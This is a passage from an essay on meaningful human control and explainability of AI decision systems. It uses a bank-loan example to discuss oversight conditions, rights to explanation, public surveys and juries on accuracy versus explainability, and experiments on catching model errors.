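Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They built it on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, as Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. On that theory, people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise and respond to reasons, and if the process that led to the action was their own rather than, say, the result of brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing, which they apply to the whole arrangement of software, people, procedures and institutions. At the bank, this includes the model, the 25% limit, the clerk, the loan officer and the complaints desk.

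The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, in a way that people can verify. For a loan, those reasons include the applicant's ability to repay and the wrongness of racial discrimination. Staff can test for tracking as they look for counterfactuals, by changing one fact at a time. If correcting the debt to £9,000 turns the refusal into an acceptance, the model responds to debt as it should. But the bank as a whole still fails the condition in the woman's case, because nothing in its procedures would have led anyone to correct the figure. If changing only her neighbourhood changes the decision, the model may be responding to a stand-in for race.

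The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The clerk who passes on refusals does not qualify, but the head of lending might if she knows how often the model errs and for whom, and has the power to change or withdraw it. The bank could not just name someone as responsible, because that person also needs suitable training and the practical means to act.

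The condition does not settle how much the responsible person must understand. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He discusses a case by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant because an accredited hiring system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it is not. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not to blame for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating. But because he cannot see why the system made its recommendation, he can explain the rejection only by saying that he followed the system. They conclude that such systems should give reasons for their recommendations, as human experts do.

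Reasons might have helped Herbert, but so might a table showing how often the system rejected Black women compared with other applicants. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, who could be whoever approved the system for use. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's own later view that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing responsibility gaps, which are cases where harm occurs but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

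### Disputes over the meaning of meaningful control

Critics complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces it to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it when calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Wood, the group gave only a passing account of what such control would require. Some campaigners later demanded human control over every attack. Wood regards this demand as a disguised ban because it would rule out missile defences that have been used for decades and must often act without waiting for a person.

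*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) likewise reports that the concept has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use directly in policy or law. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead, which doesn't specify what is appropriate in which context.

Wood also doubts that control requires tracking. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, which is dangerous for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has simply forgotten a moral obligation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner is part of the system, and that the system as a whole failed to track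 a relevant reason. On their view, a careless owner loses meaningful control. A bank that never checks its records could likewise be said either to lack meaningful control or to have control and use it badly.

Kozlovski raises a different problem. Sometimes the relevant reasons favour no option over the others, even though the options are not equally good. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A bank with money for one more loan might face a similar choice between an applicant with a high income and a short credit record and another with a modest income and a long one. Its model will still rank one of them first. The tracking condition does not determine which it should be, and an accurate list of the factors behind the ranking could give the false impression that the reasons settled the choice.

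### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from a more practical question, namely when a person overseeing a system can reduce the risks it creates. They name four conditions, given here with the loan officer as the overseer:

- *Causal power*: the officer can change the system or its effects. If the bank ignores her objections by default, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
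- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, or work so dull that nobody could stay attentive, may prevent this.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks. A racist officer who overturned acceptances of Black applicants might meet the other conditions but not this one.

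An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three also makes her morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist officer is therefore responsible for what he does, but is not an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts.

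Explanations of outputs are one of several aids to epistemic access. Others include training with examples of the system's errors, subject expertise, clear labels for the input data, and software that selects which outputs a person should review. Sterz and colleagues also describe how information can make a person's judgment worse. A judge who sees a high risk score may start to notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it, so they mention the option of showing people the output only after they have made up their own minds. If that works, the loan officer should first read the application without the score.

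*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a related account, in which effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The first two conditions are distinct, because even an excellent loan officer would miss the repaid loan if her screen showed only a score of 31%.

Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman have proposed that, to contest an output, operators need information that can defeat it. In the theory of knowledge, a defeater is information that removes someone's justification for a belief, either by giving evidence that the belief is false or by showing that the grounds for it are bad. Proof that the woman has large savings that were not among the model's inputs would be evidence against the high risk score. A letter confirming that she has repaid the old loan would show that the score rests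 on a false figure. A test report showing that the model does badly on people like her would also undermine the grounds for the score, by casting doubt on the model itself.

None of these items explains why the model produced 31%. An explanation would still help the officer find them, because if she learns that a £15,000 debt raised the score most, she knows which record to check first. Designing for defeaters is therefore less demanding than making the model understandable, and possibly more useful for an officer with many files to review.

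### Why an accurate system may not produce good decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter, as defenders of reliability hold, but argues that a system's accuracy alone does not determine them. In high-risk settings, a person usually decides whether to follow the system's output, and may follow wrong outputs or overrule right ones.

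A little arithmetic, which is not Buijsman's, shows how much this matters. Assume that there are only two possible decisions, so that overturning a wrong one always makes it right. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *w* is the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns, and *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the officer overturns 10% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. The final decisions are then right 81% + 3% = 84% of the time. She is three times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, and she still makes things worse.

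She improves on the system only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for a system with 90% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. As with the emergency calls, she needs an explanation that helps her pick out the wrong outputs. An explanation that only makes her more or less willing to follow the system in general moves *c* and *w* in the same direction.

Defenders of reliability can use the same arithmetic to argue for removing the officer and letting the system decide. Buijsman's argument is persuasive mainly where law or prudence keeps a person involved, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. He also admits that in experiments, common explanation methods have done little to improve how people use AI advice, though he is somewhat encouraged by a few studies with explanations designed for the task.

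He has a more general reason for optimism. People explain important decisions to one another even though this takes effort, and he thinks they probably would not unless explaining them improved their decisions. That is plausible, but people also give reasons out of courtesy or to protect themselves from blame.

His other argument is about correcting mistakes over time. The woman can contest the wrong debt figure if the bank discloses its data. If the figure is right but the model treats a student loan like credit card debt, she might reasonably object, but only if she knows about it. Buijsman therefore thinks that disclosing data and error rates is not enough when someone disputes the reasoning. He considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer to let people suggest a different boundary between acceptance and refusal, which would require the system to justify its own. He replies that nobody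 is sure where an opaque model's present boundary lies.

Buijsman is more cautious about whether explanations help engineers repair systems. Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and anyone can guess the cause from the shape and colour. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose. Even when engineers know the cause, they can often do little except retrain the model on more or different data. However, he sees promise in newer methods for finding and changing the parts of a network that produce a behaviour.

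### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman does not conclude that organisations must stop using opaque AI for important decisions. In his view, they must be able to explain the final decision, and they can often do this by giving the AI a different job. He describes three cases:

- A system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. Doctors can then explain the diagnosis by the test results.
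- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently. A woman went for further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer.
- At a health insurer, software pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees assess all the others without help from AI, so that whoever rejects a claim can say why.

The bank could copy the insurer. Its model would approve the safest applicants, and a loan officer would decide about everyone else without seeing the score. The officer could then give the refused woman the actual reasons. This proposal is more permissive than Robbins's view that nobody should use opaque machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation.

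These arrangements leave gaps. A doctor can explain a diagnosis by the tests she ordered, but not why the system never suggested a test that would have changed it. An employee who knows that the software pays the easy claims can tell that it did not pay this one, which could influence her as a low score would. And if the bank's model sent Black applicants to the slower manual review more often than white applicants with similar finances, the bank could explain each refusal but not the delay. Buijsman holds that approvals do not need contesting. That seems right for the people who receive them, but others may want to know why they had to wait.

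He also states a limit to the argument from outcomes. If an opaque system produces better results once people use it, despite all these difficulties, then any argument for a less accurate process that people can explain must rest on something other than outcomes.

### Control over one's own life

So far, control has meant an organisation's control over its system. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, focuses on the people the organisation makes decisions about. She argues that they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot freely leave. She argues that the interest is weighty, that opacity seriously threatens it, and that a right to explanation is necessary to protect it without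 imposing an excessive burden.

The explanations she has in mind cover how the rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules. Some of this information is useful only before a decision. If the woman knows that debt above 40% of income counts heavily, she can pay some of it off before she applies. Other information lets her hold the bank to account afterwards. Buijsman points out that arguments of this type do not depend on better outcomes. Even if the results were the same, it would matter whether people had been able to influence them.

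A welfare office fits Vredenburgh's description better than a bank does, because an applicant refused by one bank can try another. The difference shrinks if all the banks rely on the same credit score.

Seth Lazar grounds a duty to explain in democratic legitimacy. According to a summary by MINT Research, his research group, he argues that the public at large must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it when necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible, so a benefits system could lack legitimacy even if every payment were correct. Officials owe this explanation to the public in whose name they act, and it may have to cover the policy behind the system as well as individual cases.

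Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations can protect autonomy. Even applicants who can do nothing to change the result benefit from knowing that, because they can look elsewhere or vote for different rules. But Taylor argues that a good case for having explanations does not establish a right to them, since providing them may be too great a burden. People want explanations that identify the factors that made a difference, in a form that suits their purposes, and Taylor thinks these may be difficult or impossible to extract from many automated systems. She recommends evaluating the outcomes of such systems instead. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

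Evaluating outcomes, like comparing error rates across groups, would not help the woman decide whether to pay off a loan or appeal. Buijsman similarly argues that publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole but gives them little to say about their own case. Taylor's worry about feasibility is also less serious for loans, where counterfactuals are easy to find.

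### Control without explanations

Some writers hold that control is impossible without explanations. Brand, a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control", because it lets people justify what they do in morally important situations. Liu and Xu treat interpretability as the basis of such control, arguing that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system decides.

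Human control does not always require an explanation. Sterz and colleagues describe a factory robot that is milliseconds away from injuring a worker. An overseer who hits the stop button exercises effective oversight without needing to know why the robot moved. The button works because the danger is visible. It would not have helped the loan officer, who could have stopped the model at any time but had no sign that this refusal was wrong.

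Before starting a system, people can also control it by limiting what it may do. Wood argues that users can control even weapons that operate with no human supervision after launch, by choosing the time, place, range and kinds of target. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery, soldiers could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. Wood compares this with throwing a grenade into a building. A grenade cannot distinguish one target from another, so the soldier has to decide beforehand whether using one there is acceptable.

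The soldiers in this example have no explanation of the weapon's individual outputs, but they know what its sensors detect and which objects it confuses, presumably because someone tested it. Wood also assumes that the users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning after launch, since it might then no longer behave as it did in the tests. Like the pill that nobody can explain, the weapon is therefore evidence against the claim that control requires an explanation of each output, but not against the claim that control requires some transparency.

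A bank could set similar limits, for instance by letting its model decide only on loans below £5,000. This would cap the harm from any one mistake, but it would not help someone the model wrongly refused a £3,000 loan. Limits and prior tests control how much damage a system can do and how often it is likely to err. Correcting a particular error requires someone to notice it, and in decisions like the woman's, noticing it usually requires information about the individual case.

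### Explanations without control

Conversely, an overseer can understand everything and still have no control. Suppose the loan officer receives a perfect explanation with every refusal, but the bank sends her 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. If confirming a debt with another lender takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 refusals, and the other 152 go out whether or not the explanation made her suspicious.

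More time would not help an officer who lacked the authority to reverse a refusal. Sterz and colleagues would say she has epistemic access but no causal power.

An officer with both time and authority may still have reasons not to use them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable. A loan officer whose pay depended on avoiding defaults would face a similar conflict.

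They also point out that accountability can backfire. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let an output stand because she does not think she could justify changing it. An explanation of the output might help by giving her something to put in the report. The bank could also require a report when she approves a refusal, so that agreeing with the model is no longer the easier choice.

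## When people ask for explanations

Suppose nearly all the letters asking the bank for an explanation come from applicants it refused. This would not show that people ask mainly after failures, because the model may have worked as the bank intended, and the applicants may have written because the decision surprised or disappointed them. To test that claim, researchers would have to distinguish errors from surprises and from unwelcome news, but they have mostly studied surprises.

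### Why this instead of that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. One of its main conclusions is that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. The foil is usually what the person expected, according to *Explainable AI* (2017), and people often leave it unsaid.

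The foil determines what counts as an answer. If the woman compares herself with an applicant who owed £9,000 and got a loan, her debt of £15,000 may explain the difference. It cannot explain why a neighbour who also owes £15,000 got a loan, so for that comparison the bank must find another difference. Finding a difference between two cases is easier than listing every cause, but the bank may not know which comparison she has in mind.

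The account also suggests that someone who gets the output she expected has little reason to ask why, because she has no obvious foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the connection to computers, citing a review by Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat for the view that users request explanations when they notice an anomaly. The paper adds that an event can seem abnormal because it breaks an ethical or social norm. So an applicant who thinks banks discriminate against people like her may expect a refusal and still demand the reason, while one who has come to regard such refusals as ordinary may never ask.

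### What prompts requests

Some of the earliest evidence comes from studies of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In one laboratory experiment, researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they used such a system for financial analysis. The users asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used the explanations and what they used them for.

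*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the experiments of that period and found that explanations matter to users when they perceive an anomaly, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to participate properly in solving a problem. The last two can arise when nothing has gone wrong. A newly hired loan officer might study the reasons behind routine approvals to learn how the bank assesses risk. An experienced one might need to know whether the model has counted a guarantor's income before she can finish her own assessment. Both would need the information before the bank decides, as people do according to the argument from control.

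More recent work gives surprise a large role. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed people scenarios involving a program that classifies texts. One group picked their preferred explanation from a list, and the other described it in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. The rest mainly wanted to know which features of the text had led to the result.

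When the output defied expectations, participants wanted different kinds of explanation than when it matched them, and they agreed less on which kind. Those who wrote their own answers slightly favoured explanations of how the system's internal workings had produced the output, which is the kind an opaque system is least able to provide. How participants were asked also affected their answers, so the experiment is better evidence that expectations matter than of exactly what people want after a surprise.

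*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that explanations are often unnecessary but become useful after a surprise. It cites work by Lim and Dey on context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's situation, and experiments by Lamia Alam, one of the paper's authors, with a simulated medical diagnosis system. In Alam's experiments, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing. A changing diagnosis is often a sign of good medicine rather than failure, since new test results should sometimes change a doctor's mind.

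The two reviews recommend different designs. Gregor and Benbasat found that people don't use explanations that take too much effort to get. They advise providing explanations automatically if this can be done unobtrusively, and through a link otherwise. Mueller and colleagues think it may be hard for a program to predict when a user needs an explanation, and suggest letting users request one. With the second design, people don't have to read reasons they don't want, but they have to notice when they should ask.

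Expert systems and text classifiers work very differently from today's chatbots and AI agents, which can hold a conversation or carry out a long task by themselves. If effort is what discourages people from asking for reasons, they should ask chatbots more often, because typing "why?" takes a second. They might ask agents less often, because someone who sees only the finished work has no chance to be surprised by a step along the way.

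### Surprises and errors

Evidence that people ask about anomalies doesn't by itself show that they ask about errors, because a surprising output can be correct, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, and a wrong one can look normal, as the woman's score of 31% did.

An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. A loan officer reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. She finds 6 of the 10 wrong outputs surprising, and 9 of the 90 right ones. If she asks for an explanation whenever she is surprised:

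- she makes 15 requests, and 9 of them concern outputs that were right;
- 6 of the 10 errors lead to a request;
- 4 errors pass without a question.

Most of her requests for explanations did not follow a failure, even though most failures led to a request. She is six times as likely to ask after a wrong output as after a right one, but right outputs are so much more common that they still account for most of her requests. Their share grows as the system becomes more accurate.

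Her requests about correct outputs may still be useful, because an explanation might stop her from overturning a good decision, or teach her something about lending. Defenders of the argument from control point out that explaining on request does nothing for the 4 errors she never asks about.

How many errors fall into that group depends on what the overseer knows. An officer who doesn't know what a typical score looks like will find few scores surprising, or nearly all of them. One who has worked with the system for years may expect its usual mistakes. If the model has always overestimated the risk of lending to people with student loans, another high risk score for a recent graduate will seem normal to that officer.

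### Importance before anything has happened

Requests show what people want at a particular moment, whereas surveys record what people say they would want in general, usually before any decision has been made. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this kind with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

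In the opening study, 170 Americans read descriptions of twenty real uses of AI. They rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. This is some evidence against the view that the public wants explanations mainly so that a human overseer can use them, since a system that decides alone may have no overseer.

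Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was that an AI be "understandable", with averages of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes uses. A smaller experiment with 84 people varied the details of five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine or a job. Participants cared more about explainability when the stakes were high and when the thing being allocated was scarce.

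Nobody had told these people that the system had failed. Another 261 Americans rated the importance of explainability for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 at every level. They should have fallen steeply if people valued explanations only as a remedy for errors. But even a model with 90% accuracy gets one decision in ten wrong, and people may have had those errors in mind.

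### When explanations cost accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for the reverse. On average, people favoured accuracy, both in a study of 112 people and in another with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions under which people had rated explainability most important.

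These results are compatible because high stakes can increase people's desire for explanations while increasing their desire for accuracy even more. The preference for accuracy over explainability was modest. In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint (calculated from the published test statistics), so a large minority of answers probably favoured explainability. In the larger study, stakes and scarcity had tiny effects.

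The slider may have pushed people towards accuracy, since few would want a system that is never right, however well it explains its decisions. Nussberger and colleagues mention that their instructions may also have biased people towards accuracy by defining it in terms of making fewer mistakes, which most people would want.

Two British citizens' juries considered a less extreme choice at much greater length. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 members of the public, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, who spent five days on the subject in February 2019. They heard expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then considered four decisions, and for each one they voted for one of three imaginary systems. According to ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), a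 report by the British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the systems were:

- 75% accurate with a full explanation;
- 85% accurate with a partial explanation;
- 95% accurate with no explanation.

The table shows how many jurors voted for each system and how many said it was very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation.

| Decision | 75%, full | 85%, partial | 95%, none | Explanation important |
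|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a donor kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors said an explanation was important, but only 3 voted for a system that gave one. At least 10 jurors therefore wanted an explanation but chose accuracy over it, much as Nussberger and colleagues would predict. But in the criminal justice case, 28 of the 36 jurors accepted at least 10 more errors in every 100 decisions in exchange for some explanation, even though the stakes for an offender are high.

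The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. In the medical cases, they wanted a quick and correct answer first, and some thought explanations could come later. One juror made the argument from failure, saying of the kidney decision that an explanation was "only relevant for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched". For job applicants and offenders, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, improve their chances next time or see that there had been no bias. This demand doesn't depend on an error, because an applicant who was correctly rejected can still use an explanation to do better next time.

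Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside medicine. They thought there wasn't necessarily one best person for a job, and one juror considered accuracy less important in the criminal justice case because the data were so subjective. If nobody can say for certain which applicants an employer should have shortlisted, it is unclear what it means for a system to be 95% accurate. People may be more willing to give up accuracy when they don't trust how it is measured.

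The kidney vote may have depended on which patient the jurors imagined. One group remarked that when you win the lottery, you only need to know that you won. But giving a kidney to one patient means passing over others on the waiting list, and a patient who has been passed over several times has a better reason to ask why. One juror did worry that the data would favour people already in better health.

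There are more reasons to be cautious about the contrast between medicine and the other cases. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas the witnesses for the other two cases were recruiters and criminal justice experts who might use such systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

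The loss of accuracy that jurors weighed against an explanation was also hypothetical. The organisers chose the three accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and ICO acknowledges the objection that this was a false dichotomy. In FICO's credit contest, using a readable model reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, not twenty. The votes therefore do not show what the bank's applicants would choose if they faced the actual loss of accuracy.

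Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation of every AI decision. The jurors seem to have agreed, since according to ICO none of them thought explanations were necessary in all contexts. Only one thought an AI decision needed explaining where a human would not normally explain it. But a vote for the unexplained system is not necessarily a vote against transparency, since ICO cautions that people who would rather not follow the reasoning behind a decision may still want other information, such as how the system was tested.

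*Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, a report page from the British charity the Royal Society of Arts, describes other juries that put more weight on control. For police decisions to stop and search people, participants wanted accountability and some human oversight. For recruitment, they worried about a lack of explainability and wanted an external auditor to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

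### What requests and preferences cannot settle

A small number of requests is weak evidence that people have little use for explanations. If a bank makes applicants wait an hour on the telephone for an explanation, few will ask, and the bank could then report little demand. People also need to know that they can ask. At a 2019 ICO discussion with industry, participants thought public awareness of rights over AI decisions was low. One said greater awareness might lead more people to use those rights, which some organisations might not want because of the extra work.

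People may also fail to ask because they think they already understand. Mueller and colleagues describe the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands complex systems. They warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem trustworthy without helping anyone understand it better. So neither user satisfaction nor a large number of requests would show that explanations help people. Testing whether explanations help people catch errors requires experiments that measure decisions.

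The explanation people receive can also be false. Nussberger and colleagues recall a case in which Covid-19 vaccines went to administrators before frontline health workers. The odd result prompted people to demand an explanation, as the abnormality account predicts. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

People's stated preferences may also differ from what they do. In another study that Nussberger and colleagues cite, people avoided relying on a program that recommended jokes when its workings seemed opaque to them. They did so even though little was at stake and they knew the program was more accurate than humans.

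Preferences also depend on a person's position. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, in contrast to the jurors' votes on stroke and kidney decisions. Part of the gap may be because the survey did not ask physicians to give up any accuracy. But physicians may also have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient, and the jurors did not have to. Nussberger and colleagues did not tell participants how the decisions in their scenarios turned out. A person who leans towards accuracy before a bank decides on her application could feel differently after it refuses her.

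Even a perfect measure of public opinion would not establish what an organisation owes. The 31 jurors who chose the unexplained system for diagnosing strokes could say what they would want for themselves, but not give up an explanation on behalf of a patient who wants one. Four of the 36 jurors thought it very important that such a patient receive one.

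## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

People often misjudge whether a tool has helped them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers therefore have to compare the decisions people make with and without them. Typically, they show everyone the same AI outputs, including a few they know are wrong, and give explanations to only some people.

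### Catching errors and improving decisions

Catching more errors does not always make decisions more accurate. By the formula for final accuracy, an overseer improves on a system that is right 90% of the time only if *c*, the share of wrong outputs she corrects, is more than nine times *w*, the share of right outputs she overturns. Suppose three loan officers each review 1,000 outputs from such a system:

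| Officer | Wrong outputs corrected (of 100) | Right outputs overturned (of 900) | Mistakes remaining | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 50 | 45 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Beth | 50 | 90 | 140 | 86.0% |
| Carol | 30 | 18 | 88 | 91.2% |

Amira and Beth catch the same number of errors, but Beth overturns so many correct outputs that the bank would do better without her. Carol is the most accurate of the three, although she catches the fewest errors.

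If an explanation made Amira decide like Carol, the bank would make 7 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, but Amira would correct only 30% of the model's wrongful refusals instead of 50%. The explanation would look like a success if researchers measured only final accuracy, and like a failure if they measured only overreliance, which here is 1 − *c*. An experiment needs to measure both *c* and *w* to show what an explanation does.

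### How well people use AI advice

Explanations could help a lot, because people often use AI advice badly. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review in which AI agents find and read the studies with little human involvement, puts the gap at 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so the higher estimate is not good evidence that the problem has got worse.

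The comparison is demanding because the combination has to beat whichever of the two does better alone. If a system is right 90% of the time, an officer alone 70%, and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss, even though the officer has improved by 15 points. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people alone were better than the AI alone, and losses where the AI was better. Given the formula, this is unsurprising, because an overseer has to be more selective to improve on a more accurate system.

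People make mistakes both by rejecting AI advice and by following it. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In a game about risky financial choices, Klingbeil and colleagues found that people who knew advice came from an AI followed it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information they had.

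Telling people how accurate a system is seems to make little difference to how often they agree with it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman also cites, people who heard that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who heard that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had a clearer effect, but people who learned that it had been right only 55% of the time still agreed with it in about 75% of cases. People don't adjust their behaviour to track records very well, which is a difficulty for defenders of reliability, even though they may be right that a good track record justifies following a system.

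### Seeing how a model sets a price

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. All saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and number of bedrooms, and the same predicted prices.

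Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used two of the facts for some people and all eight for others. Half the people in each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw a black box. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice flats, everyone estimated prices for ten ordinary flats and then two odd ones. The last flat, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, because it did not adjust the value of a bathroom for the number of bedrooms.

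People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, even though adopting the model's price would have made them more accurate. On the flat with three bathrooms, where the model's price was far too high, people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who saw a black box.

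The second experiment, with 750 people, used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States and gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This time, those who saw a formula were neither better nor worse at correcting the mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat's odd layout. They also thought that people's earlier guesses might have influenced their price estimates. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price themselves. People who could see the formula guessed well, so they had an inflated figure in mind when they made their own estimate. People with the black box guessed too low because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, and this mistake may have helped them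 estimate the price.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and used only the two-fact model. Some participants saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, as before, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who saw the black box. With the warning, both groups' estimates improved, and there was no significant difference between them. The warning therefore helped people correct the model, which the formula had not done, even though the warning explained nothing about how the model worked.

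The participants were laypeople working for a small fixed fee, and a professional with something at stake might read a formula more carefully. The experiments also tested a narrow kind of transparency. All the participants could see the facts about the flat and did not have to judge whether they were correct. Because the experiments varied only the formula, they do not show whether disclosing the debt figure would help in the case of the woman with the repaid loan.

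Seeing the formula did help the researchers. They noticed its heavy weighting of bathrooms and used this to design flats that the model would get wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. A bank's developers could use transparency in the same way before deploying a model. They would have time to look for whole classes of errors, whereas a loan officer reviews one application at a time with many more waiting.

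### Explanations that make checking easier

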